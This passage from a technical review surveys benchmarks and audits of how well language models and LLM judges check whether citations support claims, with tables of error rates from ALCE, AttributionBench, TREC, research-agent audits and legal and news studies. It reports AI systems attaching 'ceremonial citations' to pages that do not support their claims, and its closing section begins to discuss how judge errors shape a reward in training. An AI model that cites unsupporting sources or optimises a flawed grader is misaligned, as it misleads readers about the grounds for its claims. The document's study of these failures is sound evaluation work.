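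If the entailment model gets every case right, recall is 2 out of 3 (67%) and precision is 3 out of 5 (60%). The last citation scores 0 because its sentence has a recall of 0.

The technical-college passage also scores 0, even though it shows who designed the bridge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which arises because the entailment model has no label for partial support. Their human annotators credited a citation if it supported at least part of a fully supported sentence, and by that rule the precision would be 80%. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a real case in which ALCE's rule marks a reasonable citation as redundant because it supports only one of the claims in the sentence. The joined passages can also be too long for the entailment model, which may then lose part of the evidence.

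The model has 11 billion parameters and comes from the group that created the TRUE collection of consistency tests. Its training data includes MNLI, which had led earlier models to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, but also PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words and often differ in meaning.

Gao and colleagues compared the program's scores with human judgments of answers from ChatGPT and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. The average recall for each system was within two points of the human figure. The program agreed with people on 85.1% of individual recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. It flagged 82.3% of the sentences that people found insufficiently supported and wrongly accepted the other 18% or so. About a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant were acceptable according to the human labels.

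The averages were close because errors in the two directions roughly cancelled. They stop cancelling when somebody uses the score to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. On ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. The samples were small, but on ASQA nearly half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers whose support the entailment model overestimated.

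A system can also get a high citation score with accurate citations and still answer questions poorly. An answer that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result scores 98.7% on both citation measures, because a text supports itself. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately. The copied answers contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's.

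### AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact

By 2024, research groups had published many small sets of labelled citations with different labels and formats. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven of them into *AttributionBench*, which has two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable". They used 13,322 pairs from four of the sets for training and tested on all seven, with equal numbers of attributable and non-attributable pairs in each.

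Their headline result is that even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on this data reached only about 80% on macro-F1, an average of the scores for the two labels. The errors are more informative. Li and colleagues report false positives and false negatives as shares of all pairs, so with balanced labels the error rates are twice as high. These are the converted percentages for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and for ALCE's entailment model, neither of which had trained on the benchmark:

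| Test set | GPT-4, false acceptance | GPT-4, false rejection | Entailment model, false acceptance | Entailment model, false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 53 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 39 | 17 | 32 | 31 |
| AttributedQA | 20 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| LFQA | 30 | 10 | 2 | 36 |
| BEGIN | 37 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 16 | 17 | 5 | 41 |
| HAGRID | 37 | 10 | 29 | 14 |

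GPT-4 accepted more bad citations than the entailment model on every set. Without step-by-step reasoning, it accepted even more, including about two-thirds of those in ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. Both models' error rates vary so much between sets that a single false acceptance rate for either would mean little.

Li and colleagues sorted more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors by cause. In over 66%, the model had missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or had failed to draw an inference that a person would draw. In another 26.8%, the annotators had seen the whole web page while the model received only an extract. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may therefore be correct for the text the models were given.

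For one of the seven sets, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged answers from the search engine New Bing with about 85% accuracy. New Bing itself ran on GPT-4, and the paper warns that this figure could be biased because the same model wrote and graded the answers.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten human-labelled datasets. Most of its claims are sentences that language models wrote, with no errors inserted deliberately. In one example, a radio guest accepts that airlines can't control the weather but says that they can control labour problems. The summary says that airlines blame both the weather and labour problems, and that "experts disagree". Nearly all of the summary's content is in the transcript, but the guest doesn't disagree about the weather.

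The paper also describes MiniCheck, a small verifier whose training data resembles the experiments that remove support while keeping the topic. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, and then writes a document that includes all of these sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gives a second document on the same topic that no longer supports the claim. Trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at 1/400 of the cost and beat earlier specialised verifiers by 4 to 10 percentage points.

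When a claim has several sources, MiniCheck's method checks each one separately and passes the claim if any of them supports it. ALCE instead joins the sources together. Separate checks avoid overlong inputs, but they give the verifier more chances to wrongly accept a claim. If it wrongly accepts 10% of documents that don't support the claim, and its errors are independent, it will pass an unsupported claim with five documents 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Errors on similar documents probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower.

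Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest as measures of LLM judges, since the GPT-4 they tested is more than three years old. The small verifiers have stayed in use longer. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) used MiniCheck and ALCE's entailment model to score free-form answers, citing accuracies above 75% on the two datasets concerned.

### Claims that depend on several citations

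Buchmann and Gurevych also report that the accuracy of such evaluators can fall to about 50% in complex cases. That figure comes from Hu and colleagues, whose benchmark has 161,174 examples. A program built these from a database of facts, each linking two things, such as a film and its director. To make an on-topic citation that doesn't support the answer, the program kept the subject of the question and replaced the other facts. ChatGPT then turned the facts into prose.

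People labelled 300 of the examples as a check. The evaluators' scores under the human labels had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores under the program's labels. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks evaluators sensibly, though it doesn't show that every label is right.

Hu and colleagues distinguish four ways citations can support an answer: one citation is enough, several give independent facts (union), several give facts about a shared entity (intersection), or the facts form a chain (concatenation). These are the micro-F1 scores of the GPT models that had seen a few worked examples. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every example receives exactly one label.

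| Model | Single | Union | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.745 | 0.559 | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.529 | 0.449 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.741 | 0.588 | 0.404 | 0.430 |

"About 50%" is a fair summary of the last three columns, but it doesn't mean the models were guessing, because they had to choose between four labels. A model that calls a contradictory citation irrelevant also loses a point, even though it correctly fails the citation. Qwen2.5-14B's score, however, dropped only slightly, from 0.68 on single citations to between 0.61 and 0.66 on the three complex types.

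One kind of error comes from mistaking a shared topic for support. For example, a system was asked for a video game's soundtrack, named one, and cited a text about the game's designer. The text never mentions a soundtrack, but evaluators often accepted the citation because the game's title and the words "video game" appeared in both the answer and the text.

Training on the benchmark raised most models above 90%, but much of the improvement seems to come from recognising the program's constructions. After such training, Vicuna-13B scored 0.93 on the benchmark but 0.38 on 215 real citations from ALCE that people had sorted into the same four categories.

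### Partial support

Without extra training, the GPT models and the larger open models that Hu and colleagues tested all did worst on partial support. GPT-4 scored highest in this category, with an F1 of 0.52. The most common mistake was to label partially supportive citations as fully supportive.

For 200 partially supported answers, people judged that the citations supported 58% of the individual facts. GPT-4 judged that 84% were supported, and GPT-3.5 93%. Three models trained on the benchmark found too little support, at 18 or 19%. ALCE's entailment model came closest to the human figure, at 44%. Splitting a claim into facts therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a judge can also accept a single fact based on shared keywords.

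*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) used 12,681 human-labelled citations from generative search engines. Annotators had labelled 6,616 as full support, 1,445 as partial support and 4,620 as no support.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how well the scores from seven automatic measures separated each pair of grades. Each result is the percentage chance that a random citation with the better grade scores higher than a random one with the worse grade, so 50 is no better than guessing.

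| Measure | Full vs. none | Full vs. partial | Partial vs. none |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE's entailment model | 92.7 | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| BERTScore | 91.9 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| AlignScore | 91.0 | 81.4 | 70.5 |

BERTScore measures only how similar the words of two texts are in meaning and does not test for entailment. Yet it did almost as well as the entailment model at separating full support from none, and better at separating partial support from none. Similarity is therefore useful on real search results, where many of the bad citations presumably have little in common with the claim. It is less useful for telling full from partial support, when both texts are similar to the claim.

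### Human assessors and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest comparison of people with an LLM judge comes from the 2024 RAG track at TREC, where Thakur and colleagues evaluated 45 systems on 36 queries. Because budgets were limited, the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first passage that each sentence cited. Assessors worked from scratch for 22 of the queries, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own.

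| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same grade as GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No Support" from assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No Support" from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each grade, and 1 when they always agree. The values here follow from the published agreement rates and grade counts. The two ways of judging ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79, because a judge that grades every system too high hardly changes their order.

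GPT-4o graded more generously than the assessors. Of the pairs that assessors marked "No Support" from scratch, it gave the same grade to 39%, "Partial Support" to 44% and "Full Support" to 17%. Thakur and colleagues say that one of its typical mistakes is giving partial credit to a passage that has a similar theme but provides no support. GPT-4o only had to judge whether the citation supported any part of the statement. Its prompt left out the words "completely irrelevant", which appear in the awkward definition of the lowest grade, so those words can't explain its generosity.

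The increase from 56% to 72% looks like anchoring, in which assessors drift towards a grade they have already been shown. The grade could also have helped them judge more accurately. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and after seeing "Full Support" from GPT-4o they might have checked again. The two conditions also used different queries, which may explain some of the increase.

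GPT-4o assigned "Full Support" and the assessor assigned "No Support" in 5.9% of all pairs when assessors judged from scratch, and in 6.3% when they could see GPT-4o's grade. The extra agreement when the grade was visible came from cases involving partial support. Assessors apparently still overruled what they saw as gross errors but deferred to GPT-4o on borderline cases, and an on-topic passage with no evidence is likely to be a borderline case.

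Thakur and colleagues then had an independent person judge 537 of the disputed pairs without help. For pairs from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. In the second condition, the figures were 52% and 37%. This favours GPT-4o but doesn't rule out anchoring. The sample contained only disagreements, so it would have missed any pair where an assessor accepted a wrong grade from GPT-4o. A cleaner test would give the same pairs to two groups of assessors and show one group some deliberately wrong grades.

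People also accept topical mentions as support. One sentence said that Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The assessor marked its citation "Full Support", though the passage was a general introduction to her relationships and didn't support the sentence. GPT-4o marked the citation "No Support". Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors in such cases rely on what they already know about the subject, as other researchers suspect language models do.

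### Scoring relevance and support separately

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked judges to assess separately whether each cited source is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the facts. They generated one long report on 25 subjects, including Amtrak and black holes, and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. They then extracted 624 claim-source pairs using a pipeline that Onweller and colleagues had built to audit research agents.

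In one pair, the claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms that approximates a function near a point, and the source is an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

Overall, 79.3% of the pairs pass on relevance, but only 18.4% pass on support. At least 60.9% are thus on topic without supporting the claim, which makes the benchmark an unusually direct test of the difference between topical mention and evidential support.

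Leung and colleagues tested eight judges. F1 combines the share of passed pairs that were supported with the share of supported pairs that passed. The last two columns show approximate error rates on support, calculated from each judge's F1 and kappa and the number of supported pairs.

| Judge | Relevance, F1 / kappa | Support, F1 / kappa | False rejection, support | False acceptance, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
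| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 / 0.636 | 0.710 / 0.649 | 33% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 / 0.551 | 0.750 / 0.701 | 32% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 / 0.542 | 0.671 / 0.580 | 18% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 / 0.523 | 0.649 / 0.590 | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 / 0.463 | 0.670 / 0.615 | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 / 0.461 | 0.724 / 0.653 | 19% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 / 0.343 | 0.708 / 0.632 | 20% | 11% |
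| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 / 0.322 | 0.726 / 0.675 | 37% | 2% |

On relevance, all eight judges were too strict, passing between 42.9 and 72.0% of the pairs, partly because the relevance prompt also asked whether the source provides "supporting information", which mixes the question of relevance with that of support. On support, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed too many pairs, and the other five passed too few. The confidence intervals for F1 on support all overlap, so the test can't establish which judge is best. Price did not predict accuracy, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

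Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem with judging support is false rejection, since the judges caught between 86 and 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. Every judge in the table did have a higher rate of false rejection than of false acceptance. But when most citations are bad, even a low false acceptance rate can produce many false acceptances.

A judge that accepts 90% of supported citations and 10% of unsupported ones would accept about 104 of the benchmark's 115 supported pairs (0.9 × 115) and 51 of its 509 unsupported pairs (0.1 × 509). A third of those 155 acceptances would be wrong, although the judge's overall accuracy would be 90%. If four out of five citations were supported, fewer than 3% of the same judge's acceptances would be wrong.

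The three lenient judges in the table are in this position. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 70 pairs and wrongly rejected 21, so over 40% of the citations it passed were unsupported. For the other two lenient judges, the share was between 35 and 37%. Many of the wrong acceptances may involve claims that nobody had altered. If 60% of the pairs had alterations and 82% failed on support, more than half of the unaltered pairs must have failed too. The detection rates for altered claims don't cover these ordinary bad citations.

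### Qualities other than support

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that support is too narrow a measure of a citation. Their example is a sentence about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book among the retrieved sources would have been a better citation. A score based only on the cited text can't show that a better source was available.

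Some sentences also shouldn't have a citation. A model may restate the user's question or do arithmetic on figures it has already given, for example to work out the calories in an Oreo without its filling. ALCE gives such a sentence a recall of 0 if it cites nothing.

Xu and colleagues had three annotators assess each answer independently. The annotators first decided where each sentence came from, and attributed 87% of sentences to the retrieved sources. They then listed the changes that the citations needed, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, and used this list to rate the original citations from 1 to 5. Agreement on the ratings was fairly good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, where 1 is perfect).

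Scores based on ALCE's entailment model correlated weakly with these ratings, at 0.41 for recall on single sentences and 0.22 on whole answers. A GPT-4o judge that scored only support reached 0.61 and 0.53, and Xu and colleagues' own measure reached 0.73 and 0.67. Their measure had an advantage because its prompts used the same kinds of edits and rating guidelines as the annotators.

The weak correlations show that support is only part of what makes a citation good by these guidelines, but they don't show how often the entailment model misjudges support. A combined rating is worse for answering that question, since a 3 could mean that a citation is redundant, that its source is poor or that it leaves out part of the evidence. It makes more sense to measure support on its own and add source quality as a second score.

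### What human labels cannot settle

Human labels limit how precisely anyone can measure a judge. Neither the TREC study nor the one by Leung and colleagues reports how often two people agree on a random sample of pairs, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4o's 56% agreement with assessors is much worse than a second assessor would achieve, or about the same.

Model-drafted labels are a more serious concern. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, six language models proposed every label and a human reviewer checked them. The models were unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and the reviewer confirmed these. The reviewer was in a similar position to the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's grade, except that here six models agreed.

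Different models can make the same mistakes. On the disputed TREC pairs, Llama-3.1-405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors (for the pairs judged from scratch, kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors). If all six models accepted an on-topic page that lacked evidence and the reviewer missed it, the page was labelled as supporting the claim, and every judge that made the same mistake was scored as correct. The false acceptance rates in the table could therefore be too low.

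GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, and both were among the six models that drafted the labels. On the 378 decisions where the six disagreed and the reviewer had to choose, GPT-5-mini still scored highest on relevance. Opus's support score fell from 0.750 to 0.672, below the 0.780 scored by GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the labelling.

Even perfect labels would show only that a judge was wrong, not whether the error came from shared words, the topic or the judge's memory. Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark CiteControl, which tests how models choose citations, uses neither judges nor human verdicts. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the benchmark's creators know in advance which ones are needed. One question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A complete answer cites both the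 document that names Kinshasa as the capital and the one that reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

To separate bad citations from bad answers, they count only questions that the model answered correctly. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 always cited it. On MuSiQue, where the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts, it cited 87% of the necessary documents. Across the models, the document containing the answer string was the most likely to be cited, and documents earlier in the chain were more likely to be left out.

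Models can cite a document that doesn't contain the answer string. Most did so almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, where there is no such string to find. Most also found more of the evidence when they had to calculate the time between two events, which no document stated, than when one document contained the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych infer that a visible answer string makes models less likely to cite the other evidence. A model might reasonably leave out a fact as familiar as the capital of a country, but familiarity can't explain the same pattern on a set of invented news stories. The method works only if someone has identified the necessary documents beforehand, which is rarely possible for an answer drawn from the open web.

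## Audits of deployed search and research systems

Audits of deployed systems check the citations the systems produce, so the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones should fail. The auditor has to work out which claim each link was cited for, open the page and judge whether it supports that claim. An audit that also scores whether the page is on topic can show how often a system cites an on-topic page that doesn't support the claim.

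Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for 14 language models working as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with links. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The agent writes its report in Markdown, a plain-text format that makes links easy for a program to find.
2. A parser, which involves no language model, extracts the links and splits the text into sentences. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the parser also assigns it to the preceding sentences that have no link of their own.
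3. A program fetches the text of every linked page.
4. Each pair of a sentence and a page gets three scores of 0 or 1. "Link Works" is 1 if the page loads. "Relevant Content" is 1 if an LLM judge decides that the page is on the sentence's topic. "Fact Check" is 1 if an LLM judge finds the sentence's facts "supported or consistent", and 0 if the page contradicts them, doesn't contain them or leaves the judge uncertain.

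All eleven commercial models scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39 to 77% on the fact check. The last column below is the relevance score minus the fact-check score, which gives the minimum share of citations that were on topic but failed the fact check.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Fact check | On topic but failed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 | 18.9 |
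| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 | 33.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 | 48.5 |

According to the judge's verdicts, between a fifth and a half of these models' citations led to a page that was on the right topic but didn't support the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same link and relevance scores, but their fact-check scores differ by 29 points.

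Onweller and colleagues give a total of 130 queries, but each model probably answered 30 of them, or a multiple of 30. Every model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of 1/30 (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on), and these rates aren't possible with 130 queries.

In some ways, the scoring is stricter than a careful reader would be. The judge sees one page at a time, so if two pages support a sentence only in combination, both fail. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the parser's rule can treat the page as a source for sentences that the agent wasn't citing it for. The relevance judge read at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the fact-check judge had the same limit, it would have counted any fact further down the page as missing.

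The word "consistent" makes the scoring more lenient. The passage about repainting the Calder Bridge is consistent with an opening in 1931, so a judge that took the word literally would pass it, even though a fact missing from the page should fail under the same rule.

### More searching and lower accuracy

Onweller and colleagues also ran two of the models with different limits on how many times the agent could call a tool such as web search.

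| Tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 45.9 | 92.3 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 43.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 96.5 | 38.0 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 35.5 | 97.9 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 37.2 | 100.0 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 99.2 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 57.9 |

The reported average fall in accuracy of about 42% is in percentage points, averaged over GPT-5.4 (61.9 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.1 points). GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial accuracy and Opus lost 28%, an average relative loss of 53%. With only two models and such different results, the average isn't a good guide to how a third model would perform.

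Most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150. The second drop may be due to chance. In the main comparison, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, far above the 16.7% it scored in this test with 150 calls. The paper doesn't report the number of citations at each limit, and the starting scores could be based on very few. A score of 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. If the real counts are near these, chance could explain Opus's decline but not GPT-5.4's.

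Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. An agent that has read many pages has more chances to mix up which fact came from which page, even if it still picks pages on the right topic. This is plausible, but the claims also change as the agent searches more. After two calls, an agent can do little more than restate what it has just read, and restatements are easy to support. After 150 calls, it can combine figures from four pages in one sentence, and each of those pages would fail on its own under the pipeline's rules.

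Checking a sample of failed citations by hand would help distinguish these explanations. If another page the agent read supported the sentence, the agent mixed up its sources. If the cited pages together supported the sentence, the scoring was wrong. If nothing the agent read supported it, the claim probably came from memory or was invented.

### Audits with human judges

Audits of deployed systems began in early 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). They trained 34 crowd workers to judge, by the "according to" test, whether each citation gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. A page that gave partial support counted as a success only if the cited pages together supported the whole sentence and none did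 so alone.

On average, 74.5% of citations supported their sentences, ranging from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat. Only 51.5% of sentences had full support from their citations, partly because many had no citation. When three workers judged the same material, any two agreed more than 82% of the time.

Bing Chat's high score came partly from copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced sentences from web pages about biological evolution. The pages supported those sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question. The engines with more accurate citations received lower usefulness ratings, although four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

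In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three research tools that draw on legal databases: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They registered 202 queries in advance and scored the answers by hand, using their own legal expertise. A separate labeler, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

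*Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI legal research tools, calls an answer "misgrounded" if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. In its invented example, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The study counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33% of responses, depending on the tool. That range includes false statements, so it isn't a rate of unsupported citations. The study also judged grounding only for correct answers, so a false answer with an irrelevant citation counts simply as incorrect.

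Several of the errors appear to come from matching words or topics. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search step matched "judge" and the plaintiff's surname, "Luther". In another answer, Lexis+ AI explained the "equity clean-up" doctrine and cited a case that discusses only the "clean hands" doctrine. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to their creations in the game *Second Life*. The opinion contains nearly the same words, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant.

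LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this claim could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

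The audit found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the four assistants' answers. This category covers claims that the cited source doesn't support, answers without a source, and claims about sources that nobody could verify. Gemini raises the average considerably, with such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers.

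The EBU doesn't give a separate rate for sources that were on topic but didn't support the claim, although the journalists recorded many of them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called them "ceremonial citations". ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but neither of its two sources contained many of the figures. When the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity listed an article about a band's Eurovision costumes as a source. The prompts included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which may have led the assistants to attach the broadcaster's name or pages to claims from elsewhere.

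The BBC had run a similar study earlier in 2025. Between the two studies, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results. This share also includes problems with accuracy, missing context and opinion presented as fact, so the drop doesn't show whether the citations improved.

### Comparing the rates

Medical audits show how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that in one of them, Wu and colleagues' SourceCheckup, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved its sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gives more detailed figures for three models answering unsolved biomedical research questions. An LLM judge assessed 4,649 citations to papers that exist and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did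 not support it. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support counts as a pass and 63% if it doesn't.

The other audits differ in more than their treatment of partial support:

| Audit | Judge | What it counts | What fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Crowd workers | Citations | A page that doesn't support the sentence, alone or as a needed part of a set | 25.5% |
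| Magesh and colleagues | Legal experts | Answers | A false statement, or a source that doesn't support a correct one | 17–33% |
| EBU | Journalists | Answers | A significant sourcing problem, including having no source | 31% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Language model | Citations to real papers | A paper that doesn't support even part of the claim | 15.9% |
| Onweller and colleagues, commercial models | Language model | Sentence–page pairs | Facts that the page contradicts or lacks, or that leave the judge uncertain | 23–61% |

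A system's error rate can be much higher when measured per answer than per citation. If 10% of its citations are bad and the errors are independent, about 65% of its answers with ten citations will contain at least one bad citation (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. Magesh and colleagues make this point about Westlaw's tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three and averaged 350 words per answer, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

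Audits also differ in how they define support. For Magesh and colleagues, a citation to an overruled case can be misgrounded even if the case states exactly what a lawyer claims, because the case is no longer good law. The same citation would count as supported under the definition used for web pages.

The questions and systems also differ. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard legal questions, while the broadcasters asked about current news, including simple facts such as where Elon Musk is from. The search engines of early 2023 used models that are now far out of date. The table therefore doesn't show that citations have become less accurate since then, or that legal tools cite better than research agents.

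*DeepTRACE* (Venkit and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80% across generative search engines and research agents, almost the same range as Onweller and colleagues' fact-check scores. But the two audits tested different systems with different methods, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

### When the auditor is a language model

*OpenBioRQ* used two language models as judges, GLM and Claude Opus. GLM judged 15.9% of papers unsupporting, and Opus 10.6%. GLM judged more of the citations from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 unsupporting than Opus did, but fewer of those from GLM-5.1 (56.7% against 64.9%). This pattern could reflect a bias in GLM towards its own family of models, but the difference on GLM-5.1 amounts to only about eight verdicts out of 97.

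The effect of a judge's errors on an audit is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the true share of supported citations, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The audit will report an accuracy of

*reported accuracy* = *s* (1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*) *a*

The support rate reported by an audit includes both the supported citations that the judge passes and the unsupported ones that it wrongly passes. If 40% of citations are supported, and the judge rejects 5% of those but accepts 20% of the unsupported ones, the reported support rate would be 50%.

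Onweller and colleagues had people review 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but they give no agreement rate or error rates, so nobody can correct their figures directly. Reported accuracy always lies between *a*, the share of unsupported citations the judge accepts, and 1 − *r*, the share of supported citations it accepts. The lowest reported accuracy was 16.7%, in GPT-5.4's run with 150 tool calls, so the judge accepted at most 16.7% of the unsupported citations in that run, provided it accepted supported citations more often than unsupported ones.

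Suppose the judge accepted unsupported citations at that maximum rate in the main comparison too. GPT-5.4's reported 47.7% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 37% if the judge never rejected a supported citation, and about 49% if it rejected a fifth of them. So the reported figure could be around ten points too high, or about right because the two kinds of error cancel.

The limit may not hold for other models or search depths, because some bad citations are much harder for LLM judges to catch. In Verma's legal test, even the best models accepted about two-fifths of the wrong pages from court opinions. An LLM auditor would miss many of a research agent's bad citations if most of them were as close to the claim as those pages.

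The judge's errors can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose two agents' citations support their claims exactly half the time, and the judge rejects 10% of the good citations from each. It accepts 2% of the first agent's bad citations, which are mostly off topic, and 20% of the second agent's, which are on topic. The audit would then report 46% for the first agent and 55% for the second, although they are equally accurate, because the second agent's bad citations are more topically relevant.

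The research-report benchmark *CompareDR* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt for its citation judge. The judge has to choose between supported, partial, contradicted and insufficient material, and must identify the passages behind any of the first three verdicts. A page that couldn't be fetched doesn't count as contradicting the claim. The judge also gives a separate verdict on whether the claim is true. It can use other sources for that verdict, but they don't count as support for the original citation. The prompt therefore separates contradicted facts from missing ones, which Onweller and colleagues' score combines.

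A passage named as support for a claim may not support it. GPT-5, for example, justified wrong pages with quotations that weren't on them. Naming a passage still makes human checking quicker, because a reviewer can start with that passage instead of the whole page. To estimate how much false acceptance inflates an audit's results, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the citations the judge accepted, without knowing its verdicts. Mixing in some citations the judge rejected would keep the verdicts hidden and give an estimate of false rejection.

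## Calculating what false acceptances do to a reward

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can correct the reported rate afterwards. In training, the errors also change what the model does. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show how.

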